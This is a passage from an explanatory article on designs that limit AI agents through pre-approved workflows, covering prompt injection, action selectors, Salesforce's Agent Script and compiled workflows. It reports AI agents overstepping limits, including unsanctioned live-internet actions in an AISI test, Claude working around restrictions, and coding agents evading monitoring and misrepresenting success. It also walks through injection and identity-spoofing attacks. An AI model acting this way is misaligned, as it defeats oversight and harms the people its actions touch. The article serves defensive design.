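# Architectures that limit AI agents' data access and actions through pre-approved automation

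## How AI agents act, and why designers put fixed workflows in between

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An AI agent is such a model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as searching a database, changing a file, sending an email or moving money. Pre-approved automation is a way of building agents that keeps the model from operating those systems directly. People, or software they trust, approve a set of workflows beforehand, each a series of steps and branches. The model picks a workflow or fills in its blanks, and ordinary code carries out the steps, checks them and keeps a record. This code is deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same result, which is often not true of a language model.

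These designs matter most for actions with effects outside the conversation, such as payments, deletions and outgoing messages. Agents are attractive partly because they can take on tasks nobody foresaw. These designs give up some of that ability in exchange for limits that apply regardless of what text the model produces.

### The agent loop

Weber (2026) writes in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* that "an LLM cannot act; it can only produce text." To get something done, the model outputs a tool call, which is a request for the surrounding software to run a named function with given arguments. That software holds the function's code and the addresses and credentials needed to access the services.

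*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting cycle, known as the agent loop. The software sends the model the conversation so far and a description of the available tools. The model returns either a plain answer or a tool call, in a format that lets the software distinguish the two. If it is a tool call, the software runs the function, appends the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The loop ends when the model returns a plain answer.

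In their notation a model $\mathcal{M}$ maps a list of messages and a list of tools to one of those two outputs, and a tool $f$ is a function

$$f: \mathcal{D} \times \mathit{str}^* \to \mathcal{D} \times \mathit{str}$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ stands for the possible states of the data that tools can read and change, and $\mathit{str}$ for text. A tool therefore has two outputs. One is a changed state of the data, which is where harm happens. The other is a piece of text that goes into the model's next prompt, which is where an attacker can get in.

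The simplest controller for this loop, which Costa and colleagues call a basic planner, runs every tool call the model requests. However, the application controls whether a requested call runs, and pre-approved automation operates between the request and the execution.

Commercial products have moved towards giving the model more control. Weber surveyed 22 systems and found that the coding agents of four major providers share one version of the loop. As vendors switched from calling their products "copilots" to calling them "agents", the way the products work also changed. Users of copilots confirm each step, while users of agents see only the outcome of several steps that the model planned.

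### A refund through an unrestricted agent

In a hypothetical case, an online retailer runs an assistant that handles customer email. A customer writes that she has sent back the kettle from order 4417 and wants a refund. The assistant has tools to look up orders and bank details, make payments and send email, and the software runs every tool call the model generates.

1. The software sends the model the retailer's standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the customer's email. The model requests a lookup of order 4417.
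2. The software runs the lookup with the retailer's credentials and appends the record: one kettle, £40, returned.
3. The model requests the customer's bank details, and the account number joins the conversation.
4. The model requests a payment of £40 to that account. The software makes it.
5. The model requests an email confirming the refund, and the software sends it. The model then produces a closing line with no tool call, and the loop stops.

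Everything went well, but the model chose the account, the amount and every step. The £40 was right only because the model copied it correctly.

### Instructions and data in one stream

The retailer wrote the standing instructions in that conversation, and a stranger wrote the email. The software marks each message with a role, such as system, user or tool. But before each query to the model, it joins the whole conversation into a single string, as Costa and colleagues describe, and the role markers become part of that text. Training can teach a model to give the markers weight, but no mechanism compels it to.

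Prompt injection is an attack that places text in a model's input so that the model follows it as an instruction. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) explains the name by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field meant for data. Programmers can send commands and data to a database separately, so that the data never runs as a command, but a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel.

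Suppose the kettle email also contains a sentence saying that the customer has changed banks and the £400 refund should go to a new account, whose details follow. At step 4 the model may well request that payment. The email would then have determined both the payee and the sum, even though it is untrusted data, meaning content that someone other than the user or operator could have written. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to hostile content and a way to send data out. The refund assistant has all three, so an attacker could also inject a sentence requesting another customer's bank details in the reply.

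Developers try to make models harder to fool by training them to ignore planted instructions. They also filter the model's inputs and outputs, often with another language model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues grant that this helps, since an attacker must then deceive both the filter and the model, but they object that such defences are heuristic and cannot rule an attack out. They point to computer vision, where more than a decade of research has not solved the problem of images altered to fool a classifier. This analogy does not show how often attacks on language models succeed, and better models may greatly reduce the failure rate. But even a low failure rate is a risk when the attacker can keep trying. If a defence let through one attempt in a hundred, and the attempts were independent, an attacker who made a hundred attempts would have a $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, chance of succeeding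 at least once.

No filter can distinguish the kettle email from an honest one by its wording, because a customer who really has changed banks might write the same sentence. The retailer can, however, decide whether refunds may go to new accounts at all. Code can check this payment rule without interpreting the email.

Such a check can fail if its rule has a gap. In July 2026 Willison described one that Anthropic had built into its Claude chatbot. The tool for reading web pages would open only addresses that the user had typed or that the companion search tool had returned. This reliably blocked an obvious way of leaking a user's data, but Ayush Paul found a loophole in what the rule permitted. Repeating a blocked request will not get it past a deterministic rule, but an attack that exploits a gap will work every time until somebody fixes the rule.

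### Errors and overreach without an attacker

The refund can go wrong even without an attacker. Costa and colleagues note that even with trustworthy data, models misread what a user wants or make needless tool calls, and that the consequences can resemble those of an attack. If the customer has two orders, the model may refund the wrong one. If the bank replies slowly, the model may request the payment twice. Injection filters can't catch these errors because there is no injection to find. Code that blocks a second refund on the same order prevents the double payment, whatever caused it.

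An agent can also take actions nobody authorised while pursuing a goal it was given. For example, if a payment tool rejects sums above £100 and the refund due is £150, a model could get around the limit and complete the refund by requesting two payments of £75.

Real cases of such overreach came to light in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had run a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks 122 times, using agents built on seven models. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public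 software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found that the actions caused no real-world harm.

The test conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a faulty task description implied that no solution existed within the intended scope, though agents overstepped in runs with correct instructions too. AISI also could not tell how much the agents' outputs reflected a belief that the scenario was fictional. The rate of ten in 122 therefore cannot be used to estimate how often a shop's assistant would misbehave.

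No agent in the incident broke out of its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. AISI had granted internet access so that agents could download tools, and some agents used that access against strangers. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026), an opinion piece by a designer of authorisation systems, calls this an authority failure and contrasts it with a containment failure, in which an agent defeats the controls around it. A stronger sandbox prevents only containment failures. AISI concluded that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

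Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, worked around restrictions on data, and got past limits in its own web-reading tool. Some of the cases involved sites run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than that in cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier in the year. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. The workarounds closely resemble the split refund, because in both the model found another way to do its task when a limit blocked it.

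The standard remedy for excess access in computer security is the principle of least privilege, which gives each component only the access its job requires. For the retailer, this means replacing a tool that pays any sum to any account with one that refunds a given order. The permission "may use the internet" was far too coarse to express what AISI's staff had in mind, and "may make payments" is just as coarse. For agents, Bhushan also asks that authority narrow each time work passes from one component to the next, and that a trusted gateway hold the long-lived credentials so that the model never receives them.

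Least privilege limits the damage an agent can do, but the model still determines what the agent does within those limits. For example, an agent that can only refund orders can still refund the wrong one.

### From process automation to approved code

Organisations automated routine work well before language models arrived. Business process management means writing an organisation's procedures down as explicit steps, branches and responsibilities, which software can then run and track. Robotic process automation uses scripts that operate existing programs much as a clerk would, copying a figure from one screen and entering it in another. Weber describes the platforms that developed around both, where trained staff assemble a workflow by connecting prefabricated blocks on a screen, with little or no programming. Some platforms use a standard notation for these diagrams, Business Process Model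 and Notation (BPMN). An event or a schedule starts the workflow, which then usually runs unattended. It may branch on conditions, but its designer fixed the branches in advance.

These scripts handle only what their authors foresaw. A script that can process a form with a field for the order number cannot make sense of three rambling paragraphs about a kettle. Many of the platforms have therefore added blocks that call a language model to summarise a message, draft a reply or route a request to the right member of staff. They may also provide checkpoints where a person inspects intermediate results, though nobody reviews the steps in between. These checkpoints may apply to every run or only when a decision is critical or falls below a confidence threshold.

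Pre-approved automation combines the model's ability to read with the script's predictability by having approved code carry out what the model proposes. In the refund case, the model reads the email and outputs only the name of a workflow ("refund") and an order number (4417). The executor, the ordinary software that holds the credentials and runs the approved steps, does the rest. It confirms that the order belongs to the sender, that the warehouse has logged the return and that no refund has already gone out. It takes the amount from the order record and the account from the original payment. Then it pays the refund, fills in a standard reply and logs what it did.

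The sentence about a new bank account now has no effect on the payment, because the workflow has no field for an account. The model never receives the bank details, so it cannot leak them. It also cannot split a payment.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state a stricter aim: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. The refund workflow does not meet this standard, because a stranger's email can trigger a payment. If the workflow's checks are right, though, that payment can only be a refund the retailer already owed.

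With a fixed workflow, the model can still make errors, such as choosing "refund" for a customer who wanted an exchange. The workflow also makes the agent less useful. If a customer's old bank account has closed, a member of staff has to step in because the workflow has no branch for her case. For some requests, nobody could write the steps in advance. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app, where the right actions depend on what the list contains.

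Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this kind of loss. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so they ask which narrower agents can do useful work while resisting attack. Designers who agree still differ over how much to fix in advance. Some allow only a fixed list of actions, while others let a model write a new plan for each request. Either approach can require a person to approve the riskiest steps.

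### How researchers test these designs

Researchers compare designs using two measures. The attack success rate is the share of test attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wanted. The task completion rate, often called utility, is the share of ordinary test tasks that the agent finishes correctly. Neither is enough to judge a design alone, because an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but completes no tasks, while an unrestricted refund assistant might complete nearly every task but also follow nearly every planted instruction.

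AgentDojo, a benchmark that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, contains 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals across four settings. Each attack test pairs a task with an attack goal. The testers plant text in the data that the agent's tools will return, then check whether the agent finished the task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. For the refund assistant, the task would be to pay £40 to the customer, and the attack goal might be a payment to someone else. Costa and colleagues ran several agent designs on AgentDojo and found that all of them, including their own, let practical attacks through when there were no rule checks on the actions.

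A low attack success rate can have different causes. The test attacks may have been too clumsy to get past a filter, and a better-written one would succeed. Or the design may leave no path from the planted text to the harmful action, however the attack is worded. The rate can be equally low in both cases, so telling them apart requires examining the design.

Both figures can miss overreach, because it involves no attacker and because an agent that splits a payment to get round a limit still counts as having completed its task unless testers also check how it did so. Evidence on overreach comes instead from records of agents at work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring and misrepresenting success, each in around 2% of sessions. These cases included agents that merged code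 without authorisation.

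## Choosing from a fixed list of approved actions

The simplest way to keep a model from operating real systems is to list every action it may request and let it only choose from that list. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this the action-selector pattern. It suits customer service, where most customers ask for one of a few things.

### How the action-selector pattern works

The model translates a user's plain-language request into one or more predefined actions. Code then runs them and sends the result to the user without passing it back through the model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare the model to a "switch" statement, which chooses the code to run based on a value. Their example is a chatbot that can fetch a link to a customer's last order or direct the customer to the settings panel for password or payment details. "Where is my order?" and "Has my package shipped?" would both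 produce the order link.

An action can also be a template with blanks. For an order lookup, a programmer might write this database query in advance:

```
SELECT status FROM orders
WHERE order_id = ? AND customer_id = ?
```

The model fills the first blank from the customer's message, and the software fills the second from her login. Neither value can run as a command. The software can also force the model's output into a set format, such as a four-digit number. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend strict formats for agents in general. But a format restricts only the form of a value. Order numbers 4417 and 4418 both fit the format, and the software needs the second blank to determine which order is hers.

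Withholding an action's result from the model stops injections in returned data. Suppose the delivery note for order 4417 contains a planted instruction to refund £400. The executor can fetch the note and show it to the customer, but the model never reads it, so it can't follow the instruction. A planted link in the note could still fool the customer.

The drawback is that the model cannot react to the result of an action. "Cancel my order if it hasn't shipped yet" requires checking the order before cancelling it. A designer can code both steps into a single action, but only by anticipating the request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this limitation serious for another of their examples, an assistant that finds and sorts files on a computer. Hard-coded commands make it immune to instructions planted in files, but they shift most of the work to whoever writes the commands and remove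 most of the loose, descriptive searching that made a language model useful there. These are judgements about designs on paper, without measured attack success or task completion rates.

The pattern does not protect against malicious instructions in the request itself. The model has to read the user's message, so a malicious user can steer it to any action on the list, with any arguments the template accepts. An honest user can accidentally do the same by pasting in text from an attacker's website. For a shop that takes requests by email, every request is untrusted data. The designer therefore has to assume that an attacker will choose actions from the list.

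### Removing the request before writing the reply

Some assistants need a model to write the reply as well as choose the action, and a hostile request could distort that reply. Context minimisation addresses this by deleting text from the model's input once it is no longer needed. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example, a customer asks a chatbot for a quote on a new car and adds an instruction to offer a large discount. The model first turns the request into a database query for current offers. The software then deletes the customer's message, and the model writes its reply from the offers alone.

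Deleted text can survive in what the model wrote from it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a medical chatbot that summarises a patient's symptoms, sends the summary to a database or a doctor, and rewords the diagnosis for the patient. Deleting the patient's message does not delete the summary, which may contain an instruction from the message. A doctor would probably notice an obvious instruction, but an attacker can hide text in characters that people cannot see.

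The designer can delete the summary too, but then the reply cannot respond to anything the patient wrote. Alternatively, the software can restrict the summary to fixed fields with no free text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this leaves no room for an injection and keeps most of the usefulness, provided that the fields can capture the patient's symptoms.

Users can still influence which facts the model looks up. Another chatbot in the paper answers questions about medicines by highlighting passages in the official leaflet. It displays only genuine leaflet text, but a user could get the model to skip the passage on who should not take the drug.

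In the refund case, with context minimisation, the software would delete the customer's message before a model wrote the confirmation email. The model would work from a short record, such as "order 4417, £40 refunded", so the message could not induce it to promise £400. A standard reply sent without a model would be safer still, but less personal.

### A furniture shop's chatbot

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply both patterns to a furniture retailer. Its chatbot answers questions about opening hours, promotions and sofa dimensions. It can also file returns, schedule installations and cancel orders, all of which customers could do themselves on the website. The shop's staff wrote the information that the chatbot looks up, so the main danger is the customer's message. An attacker might trick a customer into pasting a prompt that makes the chatbot look up her details and hide them in a link.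 If she clicks the link, it sends her details to the attacker. A prankster might get the chatbot to disparage the company, then post a screenshot.

The loosest design puts a classifier in front of the agent to check whether each message is about furniture. Because the classifier judges each message as a whole, an attacker can get an unrelated request through by attaching it to a question about sofas.

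A stricter design uses the action-selector pattern, with a list of requests that an honest customer might make. The software converts each incoming message into an embedding, a list of numbers constructed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then compares the message with every listed request, for instance by cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{sim}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

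Here $a$ and $b$ are the two embeddings, and a value near 1 means they point in almost the same direction. If the message is similar enough to a listed request, the software runs that request and sends back the result. An attacker can craft a message whose embedding is close to that of a listed request, but they gain little if every request on the list is safe to run.

A fixed list can fail on honest requests that nobody foresaw. Suppose a customer writes that her wardrobe arrived with two hinges missing and asks the shop to send them. If the list covers only returns, installations and cancellations, her message may not be similar enough to any of them, and the chatbot will refuse it. The shop could lower the similarity threshold, but the chatbot might then match her message to the nearest listed request, perhaps "file a return", and send a van to collect the wardrobe.

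A better response is to pass refused messages to staff and add "send missing parts" to the list once someone has decided how much it may cost and how often a customer may use it. A model could draft the new entry, but the approved actions will still lag behind what customers ask for.

If the shop wants a model to summarise or format results, context minimisation applies again. The model receives the cleaned-up request and the result, but not the customer's own words.

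A fixed list of actions doesn't establish whose order the chatbot is handling. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that in a poor implementation, a user could get the chatbot to return somebody else's furniture. The shop can require the customer's credentials when an action starts, or restrict the whole session to that customer's data. Their general rule is that an agent should never have more access than the user it is working for.

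### Salesforce's refund test and change of course

Salesforce sells customer-management software and Agentforce, a platform businesses use to build agents. It ran into the identity problem in early 2025, when its engineers were attacking an early refund agent to find weaknesses. Phil Mui recounts in *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable* that one engineer typed the deliberately absurd phrase "my very valid and very verified email". The model accepted this as proof of identity and prepared to issue the refund.

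The engineer's phrase contained no command, only an assertion of what the procedure required, so a filter looking for planted instructions would have had little to catch. Mui, who heads Agentforce's software engineering, does not give a failure rate or name the model, and newer models may well reject that phrase. But even a more sceptical model cannot establish who is typing if it has only the conversation to go on.

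By late 2025 Salesforce executives were openly expressing doubts about LLMs. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*, which draws on reporting by The Information, quotes Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice president of product marketing: "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago." She blamed the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore instructions. The company also had trouble with "drift", in which an agent stops pursuing its goal after a distracting question. In *Agentforce's Agent Graph*, Mui describes a home builder's agent helping someone complete an enquiry form. If the user asks about the weather in Austin, the agent may never return to the form.

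A spokesperson denied that Salesforce was backing away from language models. Morgan's *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* reports a fuller reply from Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of Salesforce's AI business, who called the models remarkable but insufficient alone and considered 90% consistency unacceptable in finance or healthcare. The company therefore kept models for conversation and interpretation and ran critical steps as code.

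Salesforce has a commercial interest in this account because the rule-based features are part of Agentforce, which The Decoder put on track for more than $500 million in annual sales. But the company had promoted its agents on the strength of these models, so admitting their limits was awkward, which makes the admission somewhat more credible. The admission is much weaker evidence that the remedy works, and Mui reports no attack success rate or task completion rate for the redesigned refund agent.

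### How Agent Script divides the work

The remedy is Agent Script, a language for writing agents. *Introducing Hybrid Reasoning with Agent Script* (Winkelmeyer, 2025) announced it as a pilot in October 2025. Agent Script puts rules for code and instructions for the model in the same file. An arrow (`->`) introduces logic that runs as code, and a vertical bar (`|`) marks text for the model's prompt (Shrivastava, 2026, *Intro to Agent Script Language Fundamentals*). The logic runs from top to bottom and assembles the prompt as it goes. The model receives only the finished prompt, which leaves out any passage whose condition wasn't met.

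If the kettle retailer moved its refunds to a chat window behind a login, the central part of its script might look like this:

```
reasoning:
   instructions: ->
      run @actions.check_refund
         with order_id=@variables.order_id
         with customer_id=@variables.customer_id
         set @variables.refund_due = @outputs.refund_due
      | Tell the customer whether a refund is due.
   actions:
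      issue_refund: @actions.refund_order
         with order_id=@variables.order_id
         available when @variables.refund_due == True
```

The `run` line calls the check without using the model. The sentence after the bar is a prompt, which the model interprets. The last block offers the model a tool called `issue_refund`, and the model chooses whether to request it.

An author can fix each argument in the script, take it from a stored variable, or let the model extract it from the conversation. Here the model would have extracted the order number earlier in the chat, and `customer_id` would come from the login session as a read-only variable.

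The `available when` line enforces the order of steps. While its condition is false, the software leaves the action off the list of tools it sends to the model, so the model cannot request the refund before the check has succeeded. A Salesforce guide for architects uses the same method for a bank transfer. Code checks that the account details are complete, that the amount is within the limit and that the balance covers it. The variable `validation_passed` starts as false, and the transfer tool appears only after every check has succeeded. The two account numbers and the amount then come from stored variables, so the model does not have to copy them from the conversation when it makes the transfer.

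The guide warns authors never to let the model set the variable that opens such a gate. Agent Script lets models set variables, which is useful for recording an order number. But if the model could also set `is_verified`, the "very verified email" would work again. Mui describes a redesigned refund agent whose workflow continues only after a verification function returns success.

Authors can make other mistakes with the order of steps. If a gate stays open after an action has run, the model may request the action again, and a customer could receive two refunds. In the script above, the check runs again after each tool call, so it should find the first refund and close the gate. Code in the `after_reasoning` block is meant to run once the model has replied, but the platform skips it if an action's output is marked for direct display to the user and the model displays it. A business rule in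 that block would silently fail to run, so the guide advises putting essential checks at the start of the next stage.

Agent Script also differs from a strict action selector in what the model reads. A script can insert an action's result into the next prompt, and agents often need that result to discuss an order sensibly. If the result includes free text, such as the delivery note with its planted instruction, that text can influence the model's next choice. The gates still limit which actions the model can choose, but they are much better at enforcing the sequence of steps than at protecting the model from what it reads.

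### What moving steps into code gains

A short calculation shows why long procedures are hard for a model to follow reliably. Take a refund with eight steps: read the request, confirm the customer's identity, confirm the return, check for an earlier refund, look up the amount, look up the original payment, pay, and write the reply. Suppose a model follows each step correctly with probability 0.98, and that errors at different steps are independent. The probability that all eight succeed is

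$$0.98^8 \approx 0.85.$$

Now let code perform the six middle steps, and assume that this code does not fail. The model only reads the request and writes the reply, so the probability becomes

$$0.98^2 \approx 0.96.$$

Out of 1,000 refunds, about 149 would go wrong in the first arrangement and about 40 in the second. The 0.98 is illustrative. Salesforce says an agent follows instructions 95% of the time, and that most companies would find a 5% failure rate unacceptable for order returns. The 95% figure comes from promotional material, but if it held separately for each step, about 66% of refunds would succeed in the first arrangement and 90% in the second.

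Moving six of the eight steps from the model into code would raise the success rate by between zero and twelve percentage points, depending on how often the model's errors occur together. One confusing email might cause errors in several steps at once. If errors always occurred together, all eight steps would succeed 98% of the time, with or without the code. If errors never coincided, the success rate would be $1 - 8 \times 0.02 = 84\%$ with the model following every step and 96% with code doing six.

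The calculation also gives every error equal weight. A clumsy closing sentence does little harm, while a skipped identity check can give money to a thief, so it matters which steps are moved as well as how many. The calculation doesn't account for attackers, who look for inputs that make a step fail. They can find such inputs for code too, if its author left out a check.

### Who checks the arguments and the identity

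Meta, the owner of Instagram, left out such a check in 2026. Its AI-assisted support tool helped people who were locked out of their accounts, and could email password reset links. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which hackers connected from an internet address near the target's home town, asked the support assistant to link the account to a new email address, and used the one-time code sent there to reset the password. Attackers briefly defaced the Obama White House account, among others.

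*Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the attacks began around 17 April and that Meta discovered the problem only on 31 May. Meta's filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* lists 20,225 people affected, though SecurityWeek notes that the rightful owners may have accessed some of those accounts themselves.

In describing what went wrong, Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, compared chatbots to human support staff, whom a caller can talk into granting access. Meta instead wrote in its breach notice that the tool "worked properly" and blamed separate code for failing to check that the email address belonged to the account.

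The two explanations are compatible, because attackers supplied a false address in the conversation and no code rejected it, but they suggest different remedies. A less persuadable model would have stopped some attackers, while checking the address against the one on file would have stopped anyone who gave a new address, however persuasive they were. *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Meta chose the address check and promised to add it before bringing the tool back. Accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, were already protected.

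Sending a reset link is the kind of action a designer might put on an approved list, but it was dangerous because a stranger could choose where the link went. Software can prevent this by filling in the sensitive arguments itself. For example, Genkit's *MCP Toolbox for Databases* documents a feature that takes a user's ID from the login token and inserts it into database queries, so the model does not have to supply it.

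The same reasoning applies to the kettle refund. In the email version of the workflow, the arguments come from these sources:

| Argument | Source | What a hostile email can change |
|---|---|---|
| Order number | The model, from the email | Which order the executor looks up |
| Customer | The executor, from the sender's address | The apparent sender, if the attacker forges the address |
| Amount | The order record | Nothing |
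| Account | The original payment | Nothing |

The customer is the weakest entry because attackers can forge the sender's address on an email. The shop can accept a fairly weak identity check for this action because the workflow pays only refunds already owed, and only to the original account. It would need a stronger check if the list contained "pay any sum to any account", even though that would also be a single approved action.

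The list becomes riskier if the shop adds a "change refund account" action to help customers whose old bank account has closed. This action moves no money itself, but an impostor could use it with the existing refund action to redirect a payment, which was the purpose of the sentence planted in the kettle email. The new action needs proof of identity from outside the email. The executor could send a code to the phone number already on file and change the account only after the customer enters it correctly. If the customer's phone number has changed too, a member of staff will have to take over.

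## Writing and checking the workflow before it runs

Somebody has to write every workflow on an approved list, which limits how long the list can be. A language model can do much of this work in advance. It writes the code for a workflow once, software and people check it, and the executor then runs it for every later request. Mistakes in the model's draft are tolerable because no code is deployed until it passes the checks.

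*Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete system of this kind. The name comes from compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions a machine can run. The system is meant for work such as medical billing, where an organisation must be able to explain each decision.

### From specification to deployed code

A person first writes a specification of the workflow's inputs, steps and rules in YAML, a plain-text format for structured data. For the kettle refund, the specification might list an order number and a customer as inputs, and require that the return has been logged and that no refund has already been issued.

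Software then selects a template, a tested code skeleton for a common type of workflow, and adds ready-made modules for jobs such as querying a database or sending a notification. It also adds standard text on legal requirements, such as the rules for handling patient data. All this goes into one prompt, and the model writes only the missing business logic, usually 20 to 50 lines. The model has fewer chances to make mistakes because the templates already include the database connections and retry logic.

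The assembled code must pass four checks:

1. **Security:** scanning tools search the code for known weaknesses, such as openings for SQL injection or passwords left in the text.
2. **Syntax:** other tools confirm that the code is well formed and that it does not, for example, use text where it needs a number.
3. **Execution:** the code runs in a sandbox on sample inputs. It must finish, handle errors and return output with the right structure.
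4. **Accuracy:** software compares the outputs with known correct answers, and enough of them must match.

If the code fails a check, the model receives the error messages and tries again, up to five times according to the project's code repository, XY-Corp's *Compiled AI*. The new version should go through all four checks, because a change that corrects an output can also introduce a security flaw. The repository's diagram shows the new version going through all four, but in the paper's pseudocode it goes straight to the next check.

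Code that passes is deployed on Temporal, a platform that can resume a workflow after a crash. From then on, ordinary code handles branching, tool choice and retries.

### Bounded model calls

Ordinary code cannot reliably extract facts from a doctor's free-text notes. A compiled workflow may therefore call a model for a step like this, but the code fixes in advance what triggers the call, what format the returned data must have, and how that data is used.

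Trooskens and colleagues illustrate this with prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides whether to cover a treatment before the patient receives it. In their example, the treatment is a GLP-1 drug, a type used for diabetes and obesity. A model reads a summary of the patient's chart and fills in four fields. Code approves the request if the patient has type 2 diabetes, or if the patient has a body mass index of at least 30 and the treatments the insurer requires first have failed. Otherwise it denies the request. Either way, it logs the decision and the version of the rules.

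| Field | Effect on the decision | Range check in the specification | Range check in the compiled code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes (yes/no) | Enough for approval | None | None |
| Blood sugar (HbA1c) | None | None | Between 3 and 20 |
| BMI | Counts if 30 or more | Between 10 and 100 | None |
| Earlier treatment failed (yes/no) | Needed alongside BMI | None | None |

The compiled code does not match its specification. It lacks the required BMI check, and it sends patients with implausible blood sugar values to a human reviewer even though the decision does not depend on blood sugar. If the model misread a BMI of 27.0 as 270 and the earlier treatment had failed, the code would approve the drug. The listing is a short illustration, and a deployed system might be more thorough. But this code could pass the security and syntax checks, and the other two would catch the missing BMI check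 only if a test case contained an impossible BMI.

Comparing a language model to a compiler is misleading here, because the model doesn't guarantee that its output will preserve the meaning of its input. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) points out that programming languages do preserve meaning. For example, if Python performed some other operation in place of addition, programmers would call it a bug in Python. When a language model writes the workflow, the checks have to catch such errors.

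A bounded call can also take in untrusted data. A sentence planted in the chart could lead the model to record a diabetes diagnosis, and the code would then approve the drug. The fixed format stops the sentence from triggering an unrelated action, but the attacker may only want the approval. Trooskens and colleagues' claim that compilation effectively eliminates prompt-based attacks during execution is therefore true only of workflows that make no model calls.

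*Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) restricts model calls further. In some calls, the model chooses from a list of candidates, such as the alarms on a user's phone, and the software rejects any answer not on the list. In others, the model writes free text, but that text can never determine which step runs next.

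### When compilation pays for itself

Models read and write text in small units called tokens, and providers charge by the token. Compiling a workflow uses many tokens at the start and few or none later. The number of transactions at which the two approaches have used equally many tokens is

$$n^* = \frac{G}{R_{\text{direct}} - R_{\text{compiled}}}$$

where $G$ is the number of tokens needed to generate the workflow, and the two $R$ terms are the tokens used per transaction by a direct model call and by the compiled workflow. Trooskens and colleagues report 9,600 tokens for generation, 552 for a direct call and none for a compiled run:

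$$n^* = \frac{9{,}600}{552 - 0} \approx 17.4$$

The compiled workflow is therefore ahead from the 18th transaction. After 1,000 transactions, direct calls have used 552,000 tokens, about 57 times as many.

Bounded calls delay the break-even point. At 500 tokens per transaction, they would delay it to about 185 transactions, and at 552 there would be no break-even point. The formula also leaves out the human work of writing specifications and collecting correct answers.

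The paper estimates that a million transactions a month would cost $555 with compilation and $22,000 with direct calls. It assumes Claude Opus 4.5 costs $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. *The Moving Boundary*, a white paper from the workflow software company Pegasystems, lists prices of $5 and $25 for the later Opus 4.7. At those prices, compilation would be about 15 times cheaper than direct calls, instead of 40.

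García-Carrasco and colleagues, at the University of Alicante, include more of the initial cost. Their compiler works from recordings of an agent doing a task, and they count the cost of both those runs and the compilation. They tested three kinds of everyday request: moving phone alarms, following musicians and deleting songs. Compilation paid for itself after 31 to 50 runs. The median compiled run cost 1/98 as much as the agent's and took 0.6 seconds instead of 46. The compiled workflows solved all 30 test tasks and the agent solved 29, a difference too small to show that either is more reliable.

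### What the function-calling test compiled

Trooskens and colleagues' main test used 400 items from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. Each item is a request in ordinary language that the system must turn into the right function call with the right arguments. UK Government BEIS's *BFCL*, the documentation for one version of the test, gives `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)` as an expected answer. The compiled system completed 384 of the 400 items (96%) without using a model at run time.

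Something must still have extracted the values 20, 5 and 0.6 from a sentence. Code can do this without a model if it has a parser suited to the wording, or if the values are already in the code. The paper describes its failures as "4% of compilations (16/400)", which implies that the system compiled each query separately. In that case, a model read every query during compilation.

Compilation saves tokens only when one compiled workflow handles many transactions. Compiling 400 different queries at 9,600 tokens each would take 3.84 million tokens, while 400 direct calls would take about 221,000. Compilation would then use 17 times more tokens instead of 57 times fewer. The paper does not report how well code compiled from one query works on another.

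The claim that every successfully compiled workflow ran with 100% reliability has the same weakness. The accuracy check used the benchmark's answers and passed only code that produced them, so running that code again on the same query will give the same answer.

The Alicante team did test compiled code on new cases. Workflows compiled from a single recorded example solved all ten test tasks for following musicians, but only four of ten for alarms and two of ten for songs. Some of this code treated details of the one example, such as moving an alarm earlier, as fixed parts of the procedure. When compiled from three examples, all three workflows solved every task. But every test instruction also appeared in the full set of recordings, so the tasks mainly tested how the code handled new data and provided little evidence about unfamiliar requests.

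### Reading 5,680 invoices

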